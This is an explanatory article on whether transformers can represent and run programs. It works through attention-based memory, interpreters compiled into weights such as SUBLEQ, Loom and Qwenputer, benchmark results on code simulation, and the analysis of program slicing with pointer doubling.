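# Transformers and program execution: what the networks can represent, and why language models still fail to simulate code

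## What it means for a transformer to run a program

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or single characters) through a fixed stack of layers and predicts the next token. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models are all transformers. Since 2019 theorists have published many proofs that such networks can carry out any computation a computer can, and some have written down the weights that do it. But "can run a program" has several meanings in this literature, and a theorem about one of them may not help predict whether a particular chatbot will follow twenty lines of Python correctly.

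### One pass through the network

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the standard architecture step by step. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of d numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Without information about order, the network would treat "a = b" and "b = a" alike.

Each layer then updates all the vectors in two steps. The first, attention, carries information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes the information to look for, the key describes the information available at that position, and the value is the content to pass on. To update position i, the head scores every position j by taking the dot product of i's query with j's key and dividing by the square root of the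 number of entries in the key. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values using those weights, and the layer adds the result to the vector at i. In a language model, attention at each position can use only that position and earlier ones.

The other component is the feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds constants, replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU), multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result to the original vector. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks a token, for instance the one with the highest score.

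One forward pass produces one token. To generate a longer answer, the model appends the new token to the text and runs the same weights again. Every pass uses the same number of layers, however hard the question is, but the number of tokens can grow. A chain of thought is a run of intermediate tokens that the model generates before its answer and can use as input on later passes.

Proofs often replace softmax with hard attention, an idealisation in which a head reads only the best-scoring position. Suppose a head must fetch the value of a variable, and three earlier positions score 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the head returns a blend of three values, two of them wrong. With hard attention, the head returns only the value at the position that scored 2. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) defines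 two versions that differ when positions tie for the best score. "Unique" hard attention reads the leftmost of them, and "average" hard attention splits the weight equally among them.

Scaling up the scores brings softmax closer to the ideal. Multiplying the three scores by ten gives the best match more than 0.9999 of the weight. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) multiplies by 9,999. With any fixed factor, the approximation gets worse as the text gets longer. If 22,000 other positions each score 10 points below the right one, together they get about half the weight.

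### Programs, traces and machines

The simplest programs in this literature are straight-line programs, which have no branches or loops, so that each instruction runs once, in order. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, give a five-instruction example. Here it is with its execution trace, the written record of the program's state after each step:

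| Instruction | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| a1 += a2 | −1 | −6 | −6 |
| a0 = a2 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| a0 -= a0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| a1 = a0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| a0 -= a2 | 6 | 0 | −6 |

Someone who wants only the final value of a0 can skip both lines that change a1. The instructions that can affect the requested value form its backward slice, which La Malfa and colleagues call a critical path. Slices usually include too much rather than too little. This one would keep "a0 = a2" because the next line reads a0, even though that line subtracts a0 from itself and gives 0 whatever value a0 held. State tracking is the related but narrower task of keeping a finite state up to date through a sequence of changes, such as swaps among variables.

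Code simulation means predicting what a program does by following its steps, without running it on a computer. To test this, an experimenter gives a model a program and its input, but no tools, and compares the model's answer with an interpreter's output.

To prove things about programs in general, theorists use the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. For each pair of state and symbol, a table gives the next state, the symbol to write, and whether to move left or right. Bates works through a machine that checks whether parentheses balance, whose table has eleven entries. The machine scans right to the first closing parenthesis, replaces it with a star, goes back to the matching opening one, replaces that too, and repeats. On the input "()" it accepts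 after nine steps.

Every program in an ordinary programming language has an equivalent Turing machine. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they take a description of another machine and an input, and reproduce what that machine would do with the input. A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every function a Turing machine can compute, some member of the class computes it too.

### Three claims in one phrase

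The weakest reading of "a transformer can run programs" concerns one program at a time:

*For every program P there exist weights such that, for every input x on which P halts, the network outputs P(x).*

Here the weights may depend on the program. Bates's software, for example, sets every weight from a machine's table, without training, so different machines get different weights.

An interpreter is more demanding, because one network has to serve for everything:

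*There exist weights such that, for every program P, there is a prompt such that, for every input x on which P halts, the network outputs P(x).*

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem of this form in *Ask, and it shall be given*. They point out that the order of the quantifiers rules out two shortcuts. The network cannot have memorised every computable function, since there are infinitely many and its weights are finite. Nor can the prompt list the answers, since a finite prompt has to cover infinitely many inputs. The two claims are closely related, however, because a transformer that simulates a universal Turing machine can run every program. Li and Wang (2025) use this fact in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, where they construct a transformer for any given Turing machine and then choose a universal one to simulate. Such interpreters also exist as working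 software. *Loom* (2026) lists one by Tzamos that executes WebAssembly, a low-level language for web browsers, inside a seven-layer transformer.

A user of a language model cares about something else again:

*For the weights that training produced, and for programs and inputs drawn from a stated population, the network outputs P(x) with probability at least 1 − ε.*

A claim that a trained model can run programs is about one fixed set of weights, and it is usually tested on a sample of programs. The existence theorems do not imply this claim, because the weights they describe may be far from the ones that training reached. Passing the tests does not establish a result as general as the interpreter theorem either, because the theorem covers all programs, and a model that has passed every test so far could still fail on a longer program.

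### The assumptions behind the theorems

Two papers can both prove that "transformers are Turing-complete" and mean different networks. Five assumptions account for most of the difference.

Numerical precision is the number of bits available for each number in the computation. Theorists assume that it is fixed, grows with the logarithm of the input length n, grows as a power of n, or is unlimited. Logarithmic growth is a popular choice because it is slow but still enough to give every position its own number. For example, 20 bits can label a million positions. With a fixed number of bits, an attention head cannot average evenly over a long enough input, because the weight 1/n becomes too small to represent.

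Depth is the number of layers, and in most theorems it is constant. A constant-depth network works in a bounded number of highly parallel rounds, so theorists compare it to circuits. These comparisons often involve two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1. TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. For NC1, the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. TC0 lies inside NC1, and most researchers believe it is smaller, but nobody has proved it.

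The choice of position encoding can affect what a transformer is able to compute. Lin and Barcelo allow any function of the position and the total length n. Such a function could in principle encode the answer to a hard question about n, and the network would only have to read it off. Qiu and colleagues require the encoding to be computable, and practical models use simple trigonometric formulas.

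The number of tokens a transformer can generate before answering ranges from none, which forces it to answer in a single pass, to unlimited, which makes it possible to simulate any Turing machine.

Context length is the number of tokens that one pass can read. In most of the proofs that *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) surveys, it grows with the computation, so after generating t tokens from an n-token input, the network still sees all n + t tokens. A deployed model has a fixed window, and once the text no longer fits, some other mechanism has to decide what goes into the window.

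Precision, encodings and context length all affect whether one network can handle inputs of every length. Kolaitis and Sengupta define a network independently of input length, just as a finite automaton has no built-in limit on the length of the strings it can process. The same weights then have to work for ten tokens and for ten million. A Boolean circuit, by contrast, has a fixed number of input wires, so each input length needs its own circuit. Cui and colleagues argue that many Turing-completeness proofs for transformers are closer to the circuit case. These proofs show that suitable weights or a suitable precision exist for each program and each length, which yields a family of networks rather than a single one. Bates's parentheses checker, for example, stores step numbers in seven binary digits, which is enough for the 100 steps its design allows, but a longer run would need a wider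 network.

A theorem is much weaker if it allows a different network for each input length than if it requires one network for all lengths. Each length has only finitely many inputs, so a large enough network could store all the answers in a table, even for a function that no program computes. The published families use far smaller networks than this, and their growth rates help show what resources a computation needs. They still do not establish what a single network can do across all lengths.

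Whether transformers can run any program depends on which properties of the network a proof holds fixed. Li and Wang keep the precision and the number of parameters constant, but they lengthen the context window to match the memory the program uses and adjust the position encoding by an explicit formula as the window grows. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fixes the encoding as well and rounds every calculation to a set number of digits. It proves that no such network, even with a chain of thought, can evaluate arithmetic expressions of unbounded length. Rounding makes the position encodings eventually repeat and reduces very small attention weights to zero. The two results are compatible because they concern networks under different constraints.

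### What a network could hold and what it would learn

A transformer's expressivity is the range of functions that some setting of its weights can compute. Learnability concerns which of those functions a training procedure can find with a feasible amount of data and computation. For example, a lookup table can represent any function on a finite set of inputs, but learning an arbitrary one requires an example of every input.

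A table that assigns one symbol to each ordered pair from a vocabulary of 100 symbols has 10,000 entries. Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer can store any such table. One way follows Bates's method for storing a Turing machine's rules. An attention head copies the first symbol of the pair to the position of the second. The feed-forward layer has one unit for each pair. Each unit computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x is 1 if the first symbol matches the unit's pair and 0 otherwise, and y is the same for the second symbol. Only the unit for the input pair outputs 1, and the next matrix maps that output to the symbol the table assigns.

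If the table is filled at random and a network is trained on 500 of its entries, the other 9,500 are independent of those 500. No learner can expect to get more than about 95 of the unseen entries right, which is no better than blind guessing. A learner can do better only if the table has some regularity and the learner is biased towards regularities of that kind.

Structure alone is not sufficient either. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of a given letter, has a simple rule, and some softmax transformer computes it. Yet Lin and Barcelo report that training seems to have extreme difficulty reaching high accuracy on it. A network that does well on the lengths it trained on may also lack length generalisation, which is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to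 Sample Complexity*, note that much of the theory relies on handcrafted weights or complexity arguments, and that little of it examines whether training can find such solutions.

The theorems show that a small transformer with the right weights can interpret any program it is given, but much larger transformers trained on large amounts of code still lose their place in loops. The best current models have nearly mastered beginners' exercises, but small ones have not. In Yeltekin's *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters correctly predicted the output of only 17 of 27 introductory programs. Stronger models also make more errors on longer runs. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning mode on gave the correct final output for 93.0% of shorter runs and 77.0%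 of longer ones. With reasoning at its minimum, it was correct on only 46.2% of the shorter runs. The cause might be a limit on what a single pass can compute, training's failure to find a solution that exists, or an input too long for the model's precision and context.

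## Attention as memory, and interpreters built into the weights

To run a program, a network has to look up the current value of a variable by its address. An attention head can do this by using the vectors at earlier positions as memory, since a transformer has no memory cells. Each write leaves a key that encodes the address, and a later read uses a query that scores highest against that key. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a version that needs only two numbers per key. Tzamos and others at the company Percepta built an interpreter on it.

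### Reading one cell

Suppose an earlier position holds the contents of memory cell j. Its key is (2j, −j²), and its value vector carries the contents. To read cell i, a later position produces the query (i, 1). The score is the dot product:

(2j, −j²) · (i, 1) = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The first term is the same for every cell. The second subtracts the squared distance between the address wanted and the address stored, so the score is highest at j = i. For i = 3:

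| Cell j | Key | Score with query (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| 3 | (6, −9) | 18 − 9 = 9 |
| 4 | (8, −16) | 24 − 16 = 8 |

With hard attention, the head returns only the contents of cell 3. Plain softmax would give cell 3 just 57% of the weight and cells 2 and 4 about 21% each. Multiplying the scores by 5.3 reduces the wrong cells' combined share to about 1%. Cells further away add almost nothing because their original scores are lower than cell 3's by 4, 9, 16 and so on, so the same factor works for a memory of any size if the program writes each cell only once.

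Keys and queries need at least two numbers each. If they were single numbers, the score would be their product, and the head could only pick the largest or smallest key.

### Several writes to the same cell

A language model adds tokens to its text and never edits them. If a program sets x to 5 and later to 8, both writes stay in the text with the same key, so they get the same score. Tzamos wants the head to return the most recent value, but the key in his post doesn't include time and he averages ties, so the head would return 6.5.

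A small bonus for recency solves this. Let token number t in the trace use the key (2j, −j² + t/2T), where T is the greatest length the trace may reach. The second entry of the query is 1, so the bonus goes straight into the score:

i² − (i − j)² + t/2T

The bonus is at most ½, and a wrong address lowers the score by at least 1, so a recent write to a neighbouring cell cannot score higher than an old write to the right one. Among writes to the right cell, the latest scores highest, but the margin can be as small as 1/2T.

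Such a small margin requires high numerical precision. With a thousand cells and a trace of a million tokens, j² goes up to about 2²⁰ and the bonus rises in steps of about 2⁻²¹, so the key needs about 41 binary digits. That is more than the 24 digits a 32-bit floating-point number keeps, but within the 53 of a 64-bit one. In general, the key needs about 2 log₂ M + log₂ T + 1 digits for M cells and a trace of T tokens, which is the logarithmic growth in precision that many theorems assume.

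Language models often run at much lower precision. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, point out that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, represents every integer from −256 to 256 exactly but not every larger one. The parabola already fails at cell 17, whose key should contain 17² = 289, because bfloat16 rounds 289 to 288. When a head tries to read cell 16, that error of 1 makes cell 17 tie with cell 16, even if the rest of the arithmetic is exact.

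Softmax makes this even harder. If a program updates one cell at every step, the second-latest write scores only 1/(2T) below the latest. To give the latest write 99% of the weight, the network has to multiply the scores by about 9.2T, or roughly nine million for a trace of a million tokens. This builds the length limit T into the weights, and the memory becomes unreliable on longer traces. A bonus of −1/(2t) has no such limit under hard attention, but its margin shrinks to about 1/(2t²). The softmax multiplier would therefore have to grow with the square of the length, so no fixed multiplier works for all lengths.

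Binary addresses avoid large numbers. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) writes each of n positions as a vector of log₂ n entries, each +1 or −1. Positions are scored by dot product. An address scores log₂ n with itself, and each bit that differs lowers the score by 2. With 1,024 positions, the right one scores 10 and every wrong one scores at most 8. The entries stay small, so low precision is enough, but the vector needs one more entry each time the number of positions doubles.

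### A computer with one instruction

Giannou and colleagues use these addresses to build a complete machine. They run a transformer in a loop, replacing the first layer's input vectors with the last layer's output on each pass. Because a looped transformer can overwrite a memory cell, rather than only append as a chatbot does, it needs no recency bonus.

Their machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ(a, b, c) subtracts the contents of cell a from cell b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or negative, the machine jumps to instruction c; otherwise it goes on to the next one. With unlimited memory, this one instruction is enough to write any program. Adding x to y, for instance, takes three of them and a spare cell z:

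| Instruction | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| z = z − x | 3 | 5 | −3 |
| y = y − z | 3 | 8 | −3 |
| z = z − z | 3 | 8 | 0 |

In each of them, c is the address of the next instruction, so the program continues there whether or not it jumps.

The input to the transformer is a matrix with one column per position. Some columns are memory cells, others hold instructions as triples of addresses, and a few at the start are a scratchpad for intermediate results. The scratchpad also holds the program counter, which is the address of the next instruction. One pass through ten layers executes one instruction:

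1. Fetch (one layer). A head matches the program counter against the addresses of all columns and copies the matching instruction into the scratchpad.
2. Read the operands (one layer). Two heads use the addresses a and b to copy the contents of those cells into the scratchpad.
3. Subtract (three layers). The feed-forward layers flip the bits of the first number, add 1, and add the second number. In four bits, 5 − 3 becomes 0101 + 1100 + 1 = 10010, and dropping the overflowing fifth bit leaves 0010, which is 2.
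4. Write back (one layer). A head copies the result into the column with address b.
5. Branch (three layers). The first sets a flag to 1 if the result is zero or negative. The other two use the flag to set the program counter either to c or to its old value plus 1.
6. Clean up (one layer). The feed-forward layer removes small errors.

The last step, a clean-up layer, lets the machine work with softmax. Softmax never copies perfectly, so a bit that should be 1 may arrive as 0.98, and over thousands of passes these errors could add up. The clean-up layer combines four ReLU units into a staircase with flat steps at −1, 0 and 1. Any number close enough to one of those values comes out as exactly that value, so each pass starts from clean bits.

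To stop, the program ends with an instruction that subtracts 0 from a cell containing −1. The result is negative, so the machine jumps back to the same instruction, and further passes change nothing.

The network has the same ten layers whatever program it runs, and a longer computation takes more passes through them. Its width depends on the size of the machine, because the columns must hold addresses and integers, so any given network will be too small for a large enough program.

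Giannou and colleagues also describe a more flexible instruction, FLEQ, that can replace subtraction with any function from a fixed list. If the deepest function takes k layers, the machine takes 9 + k layers. A calculator takes 12 layers, and inverting a matrix or training a small neural network by gradient descent takes 13. Some of these functions are approximate. The calculator builds square roots and reciprocals by adding up smooth curves, one per attention head, so its accuracy depends on the number of heads.

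### Compiling source code into weights

In the SUBLEQ machine the program is part of the input, and the weights are the same for every program. A compiler can also put a program into the weights themselves. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav laid the groundwork in 2021 with RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing language, whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. *Select* compares a value at each position with values at all the others and marks the pairs that match. *Aggregate* averages the contents of the marked positions. Together they do the work of an attention head, and other operations change each position separately, like a feed-forward layer. A memory read in RASP looks like this:

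`aggregate(select(address, pointer, ==), contents)`

If cells 1, 2 and 3 contain 7, 4 and 9, and the pointer at the last position is 3, *select* marks only the third cell and *aggregate* returns 9. If two cells had the address 3, *aggregate* would return the average of their values, as attention does when scores tie.

In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler for RASP. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own entries in the vectors. It turns each select–aggregate pair into an attention head and each position-by-position operation into a feed-forward layer, and arranges them so that every step comes after the ones it depends on. Lindner and colleagues wanted test cases for interpretability research, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers already know the mechanism in a compiled network, so they can check whether their tools find it.

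A RASP program cannot loop for as long as its input requires, and running more steps in sequence takes more layers. Giannou and colleagues note that nobody has established whether RASP is Turing-complete. Peter Shaw, James Cohan and colleagues added loops in *ALTA* (A Language for Transformer Analysis, 2025). Its compiler produces weights for a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. ALTA also includes an interpreter that runs the program symbolically, so researchers can compare that run with the network's.

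Tracr and ALTA build a separate network for each program, which fits only the weakest reading of "a transformer can run programs". The SUBLEQ machine is a single network that interprets any program that fits in its input.

### Two interpreters that run C programs

Mehmet Kerem Turkcan's *Loom* extends the SUBLEQ machine from one instruction to 22 and reduces it from ten layers to eight. Turkcan derived the weights by hand from the machine's design, without training. A compiler produces the program from a subset of C. The program and its data are stored together in the matrix that the network updates on every pass.

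All 22 instructions share one layer that subtracts. Adding c to b is the same as subtracting −c from b, and copying c is the same as subtracting 0 from it. An earlier layer prepares the two operands so that their difference is the result of the current instruction.

The subtraction itself takes one layer instead of three. To find the bit with place value P in a − b, the layer needs only the difference D between the remainders of a and b after division by 2P. The bit is 1 if D lies between −P and −1 or between P and 2P − 1, and 0 otherwise. For the twos bit of 5 − 3, the remainders after division by 4 are 1 and 3, so D is −2. This lies in the first range, so the bit is 1. A pair of ReLU units can test whether an integer has reached a threshold. If t is the integer minus the threshold, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is 1 when t is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Three such pairs are enough to recognise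 the two ranges. Turkcan checked all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs, and every result was right.

Loom's standard version has 4.7 million weights, of which 99.9% are zero. It has room for 928 instructions and 64 memory cells, each holding an 8-bit integer. Turkcan used it to run a sorting program, a game of Snake, a simple first-person shooter and a Sudoku solver. Loom passed all 111 tests, which included loops of up to 1,000 steps. It is slow for a computer. Each instruction takes about 10 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, so one update of the shooter, which needs about 500 instructions, takes about five seconds.

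Softmax is accurate enough here because Loom uses binary addresses, multiplies its scores by 10 and cleans up the bits on every pass. But the FIND instruction, which searches for the cell that contains a given value, needs a unique match. If two cells contain the value, the head returns the average of their addresses, which may be the address of neither. Loom's compiler relies on there being only one match and does not check for duplicates.

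Tzamos's interpreter is closer to a language model, because it writes out its trace one token at a time. It receives the program as input tokens in WebAssembly, which a compiler can produce from C. The network has seven layers and vectors of 36 numbers, divided among 18 heads with two-number keys. Based on the dimensions in Tzamos's code, it has about 64,000 weights, not counting those for the vocabulary. Tzamos writes in one place that the model "learns an interpreter", but he also describes generating the weights with software instead of training.

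WebAssembly keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values where only the top is in use. To compute 3 + 5, the network writes a trace that puts 3 on the stack, then 5, and then replaces both with 8. Over these three steps, the number of values on the stack changes by +1, +1 and −1. An attention head whose keys are all identical averages these changes to ⅓, and multiplying by the three steps gives 1, the current height of the stack. Another head can then use this number as the address of the top value. The network finds its place in the program the same way, by adding up all the moves so far.

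Ordinary attention would make this very slow on long traces, because it compares each new token with every earlier one. For a trace of a million tokens, each head would make about 500 billion comparisons. Two-number keys allow a shortcut. Each key is a point in the plane, each query is a direction, and the best match is the point furthest in that direction. This point is always on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around all the points. Along the upper side of the hull, the score rises to a peak and then falls, so a binary search can find the peak in about log₂ t steps. A million tokens then take about 20 million steps per head. With the recency bonus, an old write to a cell lies directly below the newer one, so the search never has to consider it again.

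The system generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. Tzamos reports that, by running a compiled solver, it solved every puzzle in a set of hard Sudoku benchmarks, including a famously difficult one in under three minutes. He argues that any correct solver is guaranteed to work because the network executes its steps exactly. This holds as long as memory reads remain precise enough throughout the trace.

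Existing language models cannot simply adopt the shortcut. Their heads use keys with many more than two numbers, and the geometric search gets less efficient as keys get longer. The search also finds only the best match, as hard attention does. Tzamos suggests that finding the best k matches and ignoring the rest could approximate softmax. He calls it an open question how capable a large model with two-number keys would become through ordinary training.

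### Processors inside existing language models

In October 2026 Divyansh Agrawal released *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026), which adds a processor to Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. The processor uses RISC-V, a standard design that is free for anyone to use. A compiler calculated the processor's weights, which fill 11 extra layers in front of Qwen's own. The model runs programs in C and in MicroPython, a small version of Python, and OpenNET's *Qwenputer* (2026) reports that it also passes the official RISC-V tests.

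Strictly speaking, Qwen3.5 is not a pure transformer. It alternates attention with layers of another kind, called Gated DeltaNet, and Agrawal uses these as the processor's memory. Attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, but a DeltaNet layer keeps a table of fixed size and updates it at each token. When the key selects a single row, the update is:

new row = old row + β × (new value − old row)

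In normal use β varies between 0 and 1, so writing 8 to a row that contains 5 with β = ½ leaves 6.5. Qwenputer's compiled layers keep β at 1, which replaces the 5 with an 8. They also switch off the mechanism that lets old contents fade. The table then behaves like ordinary computer memory, and reads need neither a recency bonus nor a sharp softmax. Its capacity is fixed, however, because the table does not grow with the text.

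When Qwen needs a calculation, it writes a request in the format it learned for calling external tools, and the processor layers write the reply. Agrawal stresses that the processor uses no external tool or runtime. However, according to the Korean forum post *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), an outside driver program has to load the processor's basic software into the DeltaNet tables and hide the execution trace from Qwen's own layers. The loaded software is stored in the network's state, and its instructions run inside the network.

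In the same post's tests on sets of 40 arithmetic questions, Qwenputer got 97.5% to 100% right, and the original Qwen with an ordinary Python tool got 95% to 100%. For accuracy alone, there is little reason to prefer the built-in processor. It also more than doubles the model's size, to 9 billion parameters according to the model card for *Qwen3.5-4B-Qwenputer*.

Agrawal's follow-up, QwenPU, adds a unit that works on many numbers at once. The programs it runs include a C implementation of another language model, which has 260,000 parameters and generates stories. Chawla and Dhiman estimate that Qwen has to process about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story, because each token advances the processor only a little.

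Chawla and Dhiman's own system, LM², removes the processor and compiles a story writer directly into 40 extra layers of the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, so each token produces one character. It is the exception among these systems because the story writer's weights came from training, which took 73 minutes on one graphics card. Chawla and Dhiman restricted the network during training to make it easy to compile. Each hidden neuron adds up whole numbers and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the sums are small enough for bfloat16 to handle exactly. The compiler translated the finished network without further training. In test runs of 300 characters, the compiled version matched the original on every character.

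The restrictions make the writer's predictions worse. On unseen stories, the LM² writer needs 1.145 bits to encode each character, compared with 0.894 for the writer that QwenPU runs (lower is better). The combined model also takes up 18.1 gigabytes, whereas Qwen3.5-0.8B alone would fit in about 1.6.

Other programmers have taken up the idea. In *nesformer*, dbreunig compiled the Nintendo Entertainment System's processor into a Qwen model. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the inventors of the SUBLEQ transformer, has AI agents write the weights. His *Weight-Space Micromachines* (2026) describes small modules, such as a calculator and a mistake detector, that agents attach to a model without changing its existing weights. The modules stay off until triggered. With them, a small Qwen model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, rose from 41% to 55%.

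In all these hybrids, a trained model still controls when the compiled part is used and what input it gets, and the model can get either wrong. Chawla and Dhiman tested this with 60 messages, half of which asked for a story. Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly sent all 30 story requests to the story writer, but it also sent four of the other messages there, including a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

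## Finding the instructions that matter to an answer

An interpreter executes every instruction it reaches, but the final value of one variable often depends on only a few of them. A network that could pick those out would have less to compute. La Malfa and colleagues say in a footnote that such a network is "straightforward to build", and they sketch one in an appendix. The sketch fails on one of their example programs because finding the relevant instructions requires a search whose length depends on the program.

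### Dependencies and slices

A later instruction has a data dependency on an earlier one if the earlier one writes a variable that the later one reads, and nothing in between overwrites it. In the program

`x = 3; y = x; x = 5; z = x`

the last instruction depends on `x = 5` and not on `x = 3`. An instruction such as `a0 += a1` reads both variables before it writes a0, so it can depend on two earlier instructions.

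Mark Weiser introduced program slicing in 1979, according to *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994). *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) defines a slice for a chosen point in a program and a chosen set of variables. A slice is any program made by deleting zero or more statements from the original that still gives those variables the same values at that point, for every input on which the original halts. The whole program is therefore a slice of itself, but shorter slices are more useful.

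No algorithm can always find the shortest slice. In Weiser's argument, a line `x = 1` comes after an arbitrary computation. The line belongs in the shortest slice for x only if that computation finishes, so an algorithm that always found the shortest slice would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Practical slicers follow dependencies and sometimes keep instructions the slice doesn't need. For straight-line programs, data dependencies are enough, but if the program has branches, slicers also keep the conditions that decide whether a relevant instruction runs.

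Weiser's method goes through the instructions from last to first and tracks a set of relevant variables, which at first contains only the variable asked about. It skips every instruction that writes an irrelevant variable. When an instruction writes a relevant variable, the method keeps the instruction, removes that variable from the set and then adds the variables that the instruction reads.

La Malfa and colleagues give a ten-line program that asks for a9. Among the starting values are a6 = 10, a8 = 9 and a9 = 10. The operation `&=` is a bitwise "and", which keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers. Read from the bottom up, Weiser's method gives:

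| Line | Instruction | Decision | Relevant variable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a2 = a9 | skip | a9 |
| 9 | a5 = a3 | skip | a9 |
| 8 | a5 += a9 | skip | a9 |
| 7 | a9 = a8 | keep | a8 |
| 6 | a9 &= a5 | skip | a8 |
| 5 | a8 = a6 | keep | a6 |
| 4 | a9 &= a7 | skip | a6 |
| 3 | a2 = a4 | skip | a6 |
| 2 | a3 = a3 | skip | a6 |
| 1 | a4 += a9 | skip | a6 |

The slice is `a8 = a6` followed by `a9 = a8`. Since a6 starts at 10 and never changes, the answer is 10. Lines 4 and 6 also write a9, but line 7 overwrites their results.

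Comments in the original code mark lines 4 to 7 as the critical path. Running only those four lines also gives 10, so they are a slice in Weiser's sense, though two lines would be enough.

### A filter that matches one name

The network in La Malfa and colleagues' appendix treats each instruction as a source variable, an operation and a destination variable. An embedding gives every variable two numbers, its current value and a unique identifier. The next layer compares these identifiers with the target variable's identifier and sets any instruction that does not involve the target to zero. Other small networks can then execute the remaining instructions.

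This is a feed-forward network without attention, and the appendix describes it in a paragraph and a diagram without giving weights. Suitable weights are easy to supply. Let D be the difference between two whole-number identifiers. Then

m = ReLU(D + 1) − 2 ReLU(D) + ReLU(D − 1)

is 1 if the identifiers match and 0 otherwise. If no value v in the program is larger than B in size, the expression

ReLU(v − B(1 − m)) − ReLU(−v − B(1 − m))

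equals v when m is 1 and 0 when m is 0. Two small layers are therefore enough to compare a name and erase what does not match.

The variable that has to match is the source according to the text but the destination according to the diagram. Both terms probably refer to the variable that the instruction writes, because in the text's example, `a0 += a1`, the source is a0, which the instruction updates.

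On the ten-line program, that filter keeps lines 4, 6 and 7 and drops `a8 = a6`. When line 7 copies a8 into a9, a8 still has its starting value, so the network returns 9 instead of 10. Keeping every instruction that mentions a9 in any role adds lines 1, 8 and 10, and the result is still 9.

If the filter matched the variable read on the right-hand side, it would keep only lines 1, 8 and 10. None of them changes a9, so the network would return a9's starting value, 10, which is the correct answer only by coincidence. If a9 started at 3, the network would return 3, but the program would still produce 10.

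The appendix also describes the critical path as a block of consecutive instructions, from the target's first appearance to its last update. In this program the block includes `a8 = a6`, which lies between two lines that mention a9. If `a8 = a6` were the first line of the program instead, the final value of a9 would still be 10, but the block would start one line too late to include it and would give 9.

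La Malfa and colleagues present the network as a constructive proof for critical paths of any length, but their own program is a counterexample. Matching one variable's name finds only the instructions that write directly to that variable. A slice also needs the instructions that write to the variables those instructions read, and so on back through the program. A second filter, for a8, would fix this case, but the network would have to find line 7 first, because only that line shows that a9 depends on a8. Each further copy in the chain would need another filter.

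### Following pointers

Slicing is easier to analyse as a graph problem. The graph has a point for each instruction and each starting value, and an arrow from each instruction to everything it depends on. The slice consists of every instruction reached by starting at the last write to the requested variable and following the arrows. Tip credits this formulation to Ottenstein and Ottenstein. In the ten-line program, the arrows lead from line 7 to line 5 and then to the starting value of a6.

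Attention can find all the arrows in the same layer. The memory read described in the previous section returns the latest write to a given variable. If the value vector also contains the position of that write, every instruction gets a pointer to its supplier.

A network that then followed one pointer per layer would need as many layers as the longest chain has steps. Pointer doubling needs far fewer layers. In each layer, every position looks up the position it points to and copies that position's pointer over its own. A pointer that initially reaches back one step reaches back two after the first layer, four after the second and eight after the third.

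A program might set x0 = 7 and then make eight copies, x1 = x0, x2 = x1 and so on up to x8 = x7. The pointer at x0 points back to x0.

| Pointers after | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | x7 | x8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lookup | x0 | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | x7 |
| One doubling | x0 | x0 | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 |
| Two doublings | x0 | x0 | x0 | x0 | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
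| Three doublings | x0 | x0 | x0 | x0 | x0 | x0 | x0 | x0 |

In the second doubling, x8 reads the pointer at x6, which already leads to x4 because the first doubling updated it too. After the third doubling, x8 points to x0 and can fetch the 7. A chain of a thousand copies would take ten doublings.

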